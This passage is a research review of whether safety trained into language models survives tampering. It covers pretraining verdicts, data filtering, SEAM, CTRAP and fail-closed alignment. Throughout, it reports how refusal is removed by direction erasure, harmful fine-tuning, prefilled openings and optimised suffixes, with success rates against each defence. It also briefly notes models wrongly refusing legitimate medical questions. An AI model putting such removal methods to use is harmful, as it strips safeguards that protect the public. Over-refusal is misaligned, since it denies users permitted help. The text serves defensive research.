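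Removing all mention of harmful effects worked, but accuracy on permitted questions fell from 73.5% to 53.9%, while the model with verdicts scored 75.0%. Part of the fall was to be expected because, according to the paper's appendix, the permitted questions include some about side effects, which the researchers had withheld. The loss still matters, since a medical assistant that knows nothing about side effects would be of little use. But the lower score doesn't show that the model became worse at reasoning or at answering questions on other subjects.

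#### The same verdicts in one stage or both

Li and colleagues ran the most useful experiment on the question of timing. They taught models the verdicts in pretraining, in post-training, in both or in neither. The models had 1.7 billion parameters and were pretrained on 100 billion tokens of educational web text. The table shows how often they complied with harmful requests when the researchers supplied the first 20 characters of a harmful answer, and when an optimiser had added a nonsense suffix to the request.

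| Where the model learned verdicts | Supplied opening | Nonsense suffix |
|---|---|---|
| Neither stage | 64.2% | 35.7% |
| Pretraining only | 65.5% | 60.2% |
| Post-training only | 17.7% | 7.4% |
| Both stages | 7.5% | 1.6% |

Including verdicts only in pretraining reduced the attack success rate on a test for base models (2.9%, compared with 9.9% without verdicts), but gave no protection after ordinary post-training. The model learned the safety behaviour over 100 billion tokens, and a much shorter stage of training that did not use the behaviour made it ineffective. This is strong evidence that learning a behaviour early does not by itself make it last.

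The model that learned verdicts in both stages still did better than the one that learned them only in post-training. Li and colleagues found that it stopped writing verdicts less often under attack and that its verdicts were more accurate. It recognised 91.2% of unsafe answers, compared with 80.4% for the other model, though it also raised slightly more false alarms.

The difference in accuracy matters more in a long answer, which is checked several times. The first model misses 8.8% of unsafe passages and the second misses 19.6%. If misses were independent, two unsafe passages in a row would escape the first model 0.8% of the time (0.088²) and the second 3.8% of the time (0.196²). Real misses are surely not independent, since a model that misses one unsafe passage will tend to miss others on the same topic. But frequent checks did help a smaller model, which complied with 21.2% of requests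 with a supplied opening when verdicts came every 100 words and 39.4% when they came every 300.

Better judgement is a skill that a model could gain from more practice at any stage. The gap in accuracy also narrowed in larger models, which learned more from the limited examples in post-training. Only the firmness of the habit bears on durability, and the best evidence for it comes from harmful fine-tuning under the developer's control. As that training went on, the model that had learned verdicts only in post-training quickly lost the habit, while the other largely kept it. But after mathematics training, the two models were about equally safe.

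The amount of training on verdicts could again explain the difference. The model trained in both stages had verdicts throughout 100 billion tokens of its data, while the other had them only in its post-training data. A fairer comparison would train the second model on as many verdicts after ordinary pretraining. To reduce costs, Li and colleagues suggest something similar, adding verdicts only to the later part of pretraining, which might keep much of the benefit.

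### Withholding knowledge

Filtering tries to leave a model without a particular ability, while refusal dialogues, good examples and verdicts teach it to behave in a certain way with the abilities it has. Tice and colleagues cite O'Brien and colleagues (2025), who found that strict filtering can leave a model deeply ignorant of a chosen technical subject and present this as a safeguard against tampering with models whose weights are public.

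The two approaches should fail in different ways. Ten examples can restore or remove refusal because the model already has everything else it needs to refuse or comply. They can't teach it a field it was never trained on, so anyone who wants the missing ability has to find the knowledge and train the model on it. Safety that comes from missing knowledge doesn't depend on refusal, so erasing the refusal direction would not undo it.

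*DETER* showed with medical text that fine-tuning can still teach a filtered model the missing subject. The model could also use the missing facts if a user put them in the prompt.

Filtering can work when the dangerous knowledge is specialised and appears in recognisable documents. It is harder when the ability can be assembled from facts that people need for good reasons, as MedSafetyWorld shows. For fraud or harassment, which rely mostly on ordinary social and writing skills, there may be nothing to remove that the model doesn't need. A filter that removes harmful material in general, as in SafeLM's safest-only version, may leave the model with most of the ability to do harm and less practice in recognising it.

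Filtering dangerous material out of pretraining data does not make a model's other abilities depend on its safety. A model that knows no virology is safe in that respect because it lacks one ability. If someone teaches it virology, it should still be able to program and do mathematics.

### Durable or load-bearing

*A Granular Study of Safety Pretraining under Model Abliteration* (Agnihotri, Jakubassa and colleagues, 2025) attacked safety learned in pretraining by erasing a direction from the activations of several versions of SafeLM to suppress refusal. The version trained with rewritten documents but no refusal dialogues or tags had the highest refusal rate on harmful requests before the attack, but answered many of them afterwards. The version trained with all the materials changed least.

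Agnihotri and colleagues conclude that combining several kinds of safety material spreads safety more widely through the model, and that safety is especially fragile when a model is trained on refusals alone. They had no version trained on refusals alone, so the claim about fragility goes beyond their results. It is plausible that combining material spreads safety more widely, but they used only 50 harmful requests, and if removing a direction doesn't stop refusal, the direction may just be a poor estimate. In their tests, the same procedure had no effect on Qwen 3, an assistant with no known safety pretraining of this kind.

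All the versions still answered most harmless requests after the erasure. This suggests that refusal could be removed on its own, even from models that learned it during pretraining, although the researchers checked only whether a model answered, not how well.

The other experiments support, to different degrees, the idea that safety taught during pretraining lasts. SafeLM kept more of its refusal through mathematics training than a conventional model did, and training on good examples of AI behaviour kept more than half of its effect through post-training. The verdicts in Li and colleagues' experiment withstood harmful fine-tuning only with the developer's help. None of these results shows that the models' skills had come to depend on safety, because none of the researchers removed the safety behaviour and then measured those skills. They report knowledge and reasoning scores only for models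 whose safety was intact.

Li and colleagues already have a model for such a test, which complied with 79.5% of harmful requests after harmful fine-tuning without the developer's measures. Researchers could give it knowledge and reasoning tests, and compare how far its scores fell with the fall in a conventional model's scores after the same fine-tuning. There is a small chance that its scores would fall further. Almost every passage after the first in its pretraining text followed a verdict, so the model may have come to rely slightly on the verdicts. But nothing in the method rewards this reliance, and the model doesn't need a verdict if it can predict the next passage just as well without one.

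## Making a model's abilities depend on its safety

A more ambitious proposal than making safety last is to build a model that becomes useless when someone removes its safety. For this to work, every practical way of making the model comply with harmful requests would also have to ruin its performance on harmless tasks, and restoring that performance would have to cost about as much as training a new model.

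The case for tying a model's abilities to its safety is clearest for models with public weights, because removing refusal would be pointless if it always broke the model. Researchers have trained models to break under harmful fine-tuning and have built refusal that works through several independent mechanisms. Others propose making a model's competence depend partly on its good conduct.

### Models that break under harmful fine-tuning

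Henderson, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Destructing Models*, introduced the idea of an openly released model that stays easy to adapt to harmless tasks but is hard to adapt to harmful ones. Harmful adaptation would take so much data or computing that an adversary would rather start from scratch. In a small experiment, they largely prevented a language model from learning to identify gender while preserving its ability to classify professions. Despite the paper's title, the method blocked only the targeted task and left the model otherwise working.

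Later methods take the name more literally. Wang, Zhu and Wang (2025), in *Self-Destructive Language Models*, describe SEAM, which is meant to make training on harmful answers damage the model's general ability. It relies on gradients. A gradient is the direction in which a small change to the weights raises the loss fastest, and fine-tuning moves the weights the opposite way. SEAM trains the gradients for harmful and harmless data to point in opposite directions, by minimising

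−log(loss on harmful answers) + loss on refusals + 0.01 × cosine similarity of the two gradients

The first term makes harmful answers less probable, so an attacker needs more steps to bring them back. The refusal term keeps the model stable and teaches it to decline. The last term ties the model's general abilities to its safety, so that training away the safety also damages the abilities.

Suppose a model had only two weights, with a harmful gradient of (1, 0) and a harmless one of (−0.8, 0.6). Their cosine similarity is −0.8. A step of 0.1 towards harmful answers changes the weights by (−0.1, 0), which raises the loss on harmless tasks by 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08. If the harmless gradient were (0.8, 0.6), the same step would lower that loss by 0.08.

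However, cosine similarity ignores the length of the gradients. With a harmless gradient of (−0.008, 0.006), the similarity would still be −0.8, but the loss would rise by only 0.0008. A model that is already good at harmless tasks tends to have a small gradient for them, so the formula alone does not guarantee a collapse. Only experiments can show whether one happens, because that depends on how the gradients change as training continues.

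#### What SEAM did to the models

SEAM did little harm to Llama 2 7B's abilities before any attack. The model's average score on four tests of knowledge and reasoning fell from 51.6% to 50.8%. After fine-tuning on school mathematics, the SEAM model scored 17.3%, compared with 18.8% for the ordinary model. Llama 3.1 8B's average fell further, from 61.5% to 55.2%.

Wang and colleagues then fine-tuned both versions of Llama 2 on 1,000 harmful examples at five learning rates. The table gives averages over 20 runs. Harmfulness is a classifier's average rating of the answers, and ability is the average score on the same four tests.

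| Learning rate, relative to the lowest | Ordinary model: harmfulness | Ordinary model: ability | SEAM: harmfulness | SEAM: ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.3% | 51.7% | 2.6% | 47.9% |
| 2.5 | 77.5% | 50.6% | 3.1% | 42.7% |
| 4 | 80.4% | 49.7% | 5.5% | 39.3% |
| 5 | 78.8% | 49.8% | 0.2% | 25.8% |
| 10 | 79.5% | 50.2% | 0.0% | 26.6% |

The ordinary model became harmful and kept its abilities. The SEAM model resisted gentle training but collapsed under stronger training, producing strings of disconnected words. Much longer training at low learning rates also made it collapse. When the attack included a term for preserving harmless skills, harmfulness reached only 9.4%, with ability at 44.6%.

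Wang and colleagues count a model as compromised if its harmfulness exceeds 10% while its ability stays above 30%. No attack in their main comparison on Llama 2 met both conditions, but three results elsewhere in the paper did. Llama 3.1 8B reached 12.6% harmfulness with 35.5% ability, and Llama 3.2 3B reached 17.5% with 40.4%. Llama 2 reached 11.7% with 49.7% when the attack used kinds of harm that SEAM's training had left out. Harmfulness in all three cases was still far below the nearly 80% that the ordinary Llama 3 models reached, but the main results understate how often attackers can make a model harmful without destroying its abilities.

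#### CTRAP

Yi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *CTRAP*, simulate an attack instead of opposing gradients. At each step of safety training, they calculate where the weights would be after one harmful update. They then train the model so that, at that point, it would answer everything with the word "error":

loss on safe and helpful answers + 0.1 × loss on "error" after a simulated harmful step

CTRAP also did little damage to ordinary use. After harmless fine-tuning, three models averaged 40.7% on school mathematics both with and without it. After ordinary and CTRAP versions of Gemma 2 9B were fine-tuned on 500 harmful examples, a classifier marked 65.5% of the ordinary version's answers as harmful, compared with 11.3% of the CTRAP version's. Some of the CTRAP version's answers degenerated into repetitions of "error".

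Two results weaken this evidence. First, the protection was fading by the end of the test. The harmful share in the CTRAP version was about 2.5% for up to 300 examples, then rose to 7.2% at 400 and 11.3% at 500. Second, the protection depended on the size of the simulated step. In a separate test with 100 harmful examples, the harmful share was 2.2% with the chosen step size, 8.4% with a step half as large and 10.8% with one five times as large.

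Yi and colleagues also report that the loss on "error" rises during harmful fine-tuning, and take this as a sign of collapse. By their definition, that loss should fall as the model collapses, because a low loss means the model is likely to output "error". They may have plotted the opposite quantity. The sample answers do show a collapse, but scores on ordinary tests after the attack would be clearer evidence of how much ability the model lost.

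#### Longer attacks

Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026), in *A Few Steps Further*, tested whether such defences hold when an attacker keeps training. They applied six defences to four models and fine-tuned each on 9,000 harmful examples for three passes, at three learning rates. Two of the defences, CTRAP and SDD, were self-destructing methods. SDD teaches a model to give fluent but irrelevant answers to harmful requests, so that training it to answer them properly should damage its ability to follow instructions.

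In all 72 runs, the model ended more harmful than it was at release, by an average of 0.372 on a scale from 0 to 1. The self-destructing method allows harmfulness to rise if ability falls with it, and in several runs harmfulness rose only as ability fell. But in Llama 3.1 8B at the highest learning rate, all six defended models finished within 0.013 of the undefended model's harmfulness score. The score also depends on how specific and convincing an answer is, so a model that could only repeat "error" would be unlikely to match an undefended model.

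Zloczower and colleagues attribute the failures to the limited attack each defence is designed for. CTRAP is designed for a single harmful step, and nothing enforces the trap after that. The group did not test SEAM, so the best evidence on how it holds up under longer fine-tuning comes from its own developers.

#### Retraining what was lost

An attacker could try to retrain the lost abilities after the collapse. Wang and colleagues tested this on a SEAM model whose ability score had fallen to 24.5%. They trained it for 50 passes on 10,000 harmless examples, harmful examples or a mixture. Its best score afterwards was 25.8%, about half its original score.

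This is decent evidence that the damage is hard to repair, though the experiment used only one learning rate. But an attacker would have little reason to repair the collapsed copy, because they could return to the released weights and try another method. A self-destructing model therefore has to withstand every method an attacker might try, not just make each failed attempt irreversible.

#### A trap or a dependence

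SEAM does not withstand every attack. Wang and colleagues also erased the refusal direction, as Arditi and colleagues had done in ordinary models, and the attack succeeded 98% of the time on the SEAM version of Llama 2 and 99% on the ordinary one. Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, found that a SEAM-protected Llama 3.1 8B complied with 73% to 96% of harmful requests after an intervention without training. They counted a request as answered if any of 96 altered versions of the model answered it.

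Wang and colleagues do not report ability scores for the model after its refusal direction is erased, so their experiment does not show directly that its skills survived. There is little reason to think they were lost, because SEAM ties ability to the path that harmful fine-tuning takes through the weights, and erasing a direction does not follow that path.

SEAM's engineered collapse is therefore a response to harmful fine-tuning, which differs from a natural dependence of abilities on safety. The model's skills formed in pretraining and worked before SEAM's 500 training steps, so they can't have needed anything those steps added. The gradient term is also easy to separate from the rest. When Wang and colleagues reduced its weight from 0.01 to 0.0001, strong harmful fine-tuning left a model with 67.5% harmfulness and 47.3% ability, much like an ordinary one.

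A trap may still be useful, since it would stop people who know only the usual method of removing the safety behaviour. Wang and colleagues also found that adding more varied refusals to SEAM reduced the erasure's success rate from 98% to 36%. But each such addition protects against one more method of removal without making the model's skills depend on the safety behaviour.

### Several routes to refusal

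In *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*, Coalson and Hong (2026) address refusal's reliance on a single direction. They borrow the engineering principle of failing closed, where a system defaults to its safe state when a part breaks.

The method runs for up to ten rounds. Each round finds a direction that controls refusal, erases it along with the directions found earlier, and trains the model to refuse harmful requests without them, so the model has to find another way to refuse. By the end, its refusals should no longer depend on any one direction.

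Across five models and six kinds of jailbreak, the average attack success rate was 1.6%. In Llama 3 8B, erasing all ten directions raised compliance with harmful requests only from 0% to 1%. When each training round had erased only the latest direction, the finished model complied 97% of the time after all ten were erased, so the routes were independent only if each round erased all the earlier directions.

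The independence has limits. Erasing a direction computed afresh from the finished Llama 3 model still made it comply with 17% of requests, compared with 93% for the original model. When Coalson and Hong supplied the opening words of a harmful answer, the finished model complied more than 83% of the time. Its routes to refusal may all act mainly on how an answer begins, which would give them a shared weakness.

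Even perfect redundancy would not make a model's abilities depend on its safety. Redundancy increases the number of parts that must fail before refusal stops, but it does not make other abilities fail along with refusal. Similarly, disabling ten smoke alarms in a house is harder than disabling one, but the lights still work afterwards.

The training method also works against making abilities depend on refusal. On harmless requests, a second term keeps the model's predictions close to those of the original model, so that refusal affects them as little as possible. The more this succeeds, the less the model's performance on harmless tasks can depend on refusal. It succeeded fairly well, as average scores on six tests of knowledge and reasoning fell by less than one percentage point in every model. In Gemma 2 9B, though, compliance with harmless requests that sound alarming fell from 100% to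 76%.

Removing many routes could still damage other skills, because each erased direction may also carry something else. A variant that estimated the directions more crudely lost 5.1 points of accuracy, and Coalson and Hong suggest that its directions overlapped with harmless concepts. In that case, accuracy would have fallen because other skills shared directions with the safety behaviour, not because they depended on it.

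### Good conduct as part of competence

The most demanding design would make a model's abilities depend so heavily on its good conduct that removing the conduct would also remove the abilities. It starts from the hypothesis that a model gets its values mostly from the part of training that taught it its abilities. If so, a model that learns to carry out long projects by being rewarded for finishing them will approach new projects with the habits that earned those rewards. A short course of safety examples might teach it only what to say in similar conversations.

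Writing "I will not do this" a hundred times rarely changes a pupil, while years of upbringing often do. This may be because moral training during an upbringing helps build competence, or because an upbringing involves far more teaching. The comparison doesn't separate these two explanations, just as studies of safety in pretraining don't separate the effect of timing from the effect of amount.

There are good reasons to doubt the hypothesis. In experiments on emergent misalignment, training a finished model on a few thousand narrow examples changed its conduct on unrelated questions, so training can affect values without building abilities. Much of the training that builds abilities also gives no information about values. Even a perfect reward for correct programs wouldn't indicate whether a model should respect human control, because no programming exercise depends on it. The most important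 factor may be how closely training resembles the situations in which people will use the model.

The hypothesis is also only about where a model's values come from. It could be true even if the model's abilities don't depend on those values, just as someone who went to a religious school can lose their faith and keep their education.

#### Changing what is useful to learn

The essay *Making alignment a law of the universe* goes further by addressing what would make good conduct useful to the model itself. A language model learns about gravity because understanding it makes text easier to predict. If the model gets gravity slightly wrong, further training tends to correct the error. Good conduct does not help with most goals in this way, so flaws in it can persist. The essay proposes revising the training text until good conduct helps the model predict it and scheming does not. *You Are What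 You Eat* (2025) shares the premise that training data shape a model's internal structure, which determines its behaviour.

The essay suggests training one model on the original text and another on a revised version, then comparing their behaviour and general abilities. The experiments behind SafeLM and Safety Reflection Pretraining were similar in that they also altered pretraining text, but neither tested whether the models' abilities depended on their safe behaviour.

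A harder problem is that a model can know what is good without acting on it. Suppose a model learns to plan chemical experiments only through tasks in which it must first work out what could injure someone. Its planning might then depend on its representation of harm, so that erasing the representation would also ruin the planning. But an attacker does not need to erase it, because the model could use the same representation to plan an experiment that injures someone.

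Honesty raises the same difficulty. A model that reasons in writing needs its intermediate steps to be accurate, so training it to falsify them should make it worse at solving problems. But it could still reason accurately and then give the user a false answer. In both cases, the model's competence depends on the knowledge it would use to behave well, but not on its decision to do so.

Removing every example of bad conduct from the training text would not solve this, because a useful model has to understand fraud to detect it. One suggestion is to split the work between a model of the world, trained on everything, and a model that chooses actions, trained only on good examples. But the first model would have much of the ability without any of the safety, and anyone with its weights could train a different model to choose the actions.

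#### Values that are hard to correct

If a model's abilities depended on its safety behaviours, they would also depend on any mistakes in those behaviours. A developer who found that a model refused legitimate medical questions, or had learned a distorted idea of fairness, could not easily correct this without damaging the model's abilities. This matters less the more confident developers are in the values they teach, but they have little basis for that confidence if those values were not tested before the model was trained.

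SEAM seems to avoid this problem. Fine-tuning the SEAM version of Llama 2 on sensitive but harmless requests reduced its wrongful refusals from 16% to 8%. The model still refused 98% of unsafe requests, and its ability did not fall. But this was possible because its skills do not depend on exactly which requests it refuses. If they did, the developer would need a way to correct the model that an attacker lacks, such as an unreleased earlier version of the weights. Going back to that version would mean repeating all the training that followed it.

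### A test with matched models

To test whether a model's abilities can be made to depend on its safety behaviour, researchers would compare two models with the same architecture, amount of training and number of safety examples. One would learn its skills and safety behaviour from separate material, while the other would learn both from tasks designed to make the skills depend on the behaviour. Before researchers remove the safety behaviour, both models should refuse equally many harmful requests, wrongly refuse equally few harmless ones, and score about the same on tests of ability. Otherwise, any difference after the removal might have existed from the start.

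Researchers would then remove refusal from both models by several methods, including fine-tuning and erasing a direction. Equal effort should mean an equal budget for finding the best settings, which Hossain also searched for when comparing defences. They should compare the models' abilities at the same level of compliance, judged from whole answers. If a model never reaches that level, it has resisted removal, which is useful to know but does not show whether its abilities depend on refusal.

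The abilities should include programming, mathematics and long written tasks, none of them related to harm. Each removal also needs a control, such as the same amount of harmless fine-tuning or the erasure of a random direction. The measure is then

extra loss = score after the control − score after removing refusal

dependence = extra loss in the integrated model − extra loss in the separate model

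With invented scores out of 100, the results might look like this.

| Method | Separate model: control | Separate model: refusal removed | Integrated model: control | Integrated model: refusal removed | Dependence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 57 | 55 | 56 | 38 | 16 |
| Erasing a direction | 60 | 59 | 60 | 57 | 2 |

An attacker can choose the method, so the dependence should be judged by the smallest figure, which here is 2. The larger figure, from fine-tuning alone, would suggest a strong dependence, but it would show only that the integrated model handles fine-tuning badly, as a SEAM model does.

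If every method caused a large loss, researchers would then test whether training on refusals alone restored the skills. They would also train the model on harmless tasks alone to measure what an attacker would have to pay to recover them. If the integrated model lost 18 points by every method but regained them for 1% of its original training cost, it would fail Henderson and colleagues' standard, because attackers would still rather retrain it than start from scratch.
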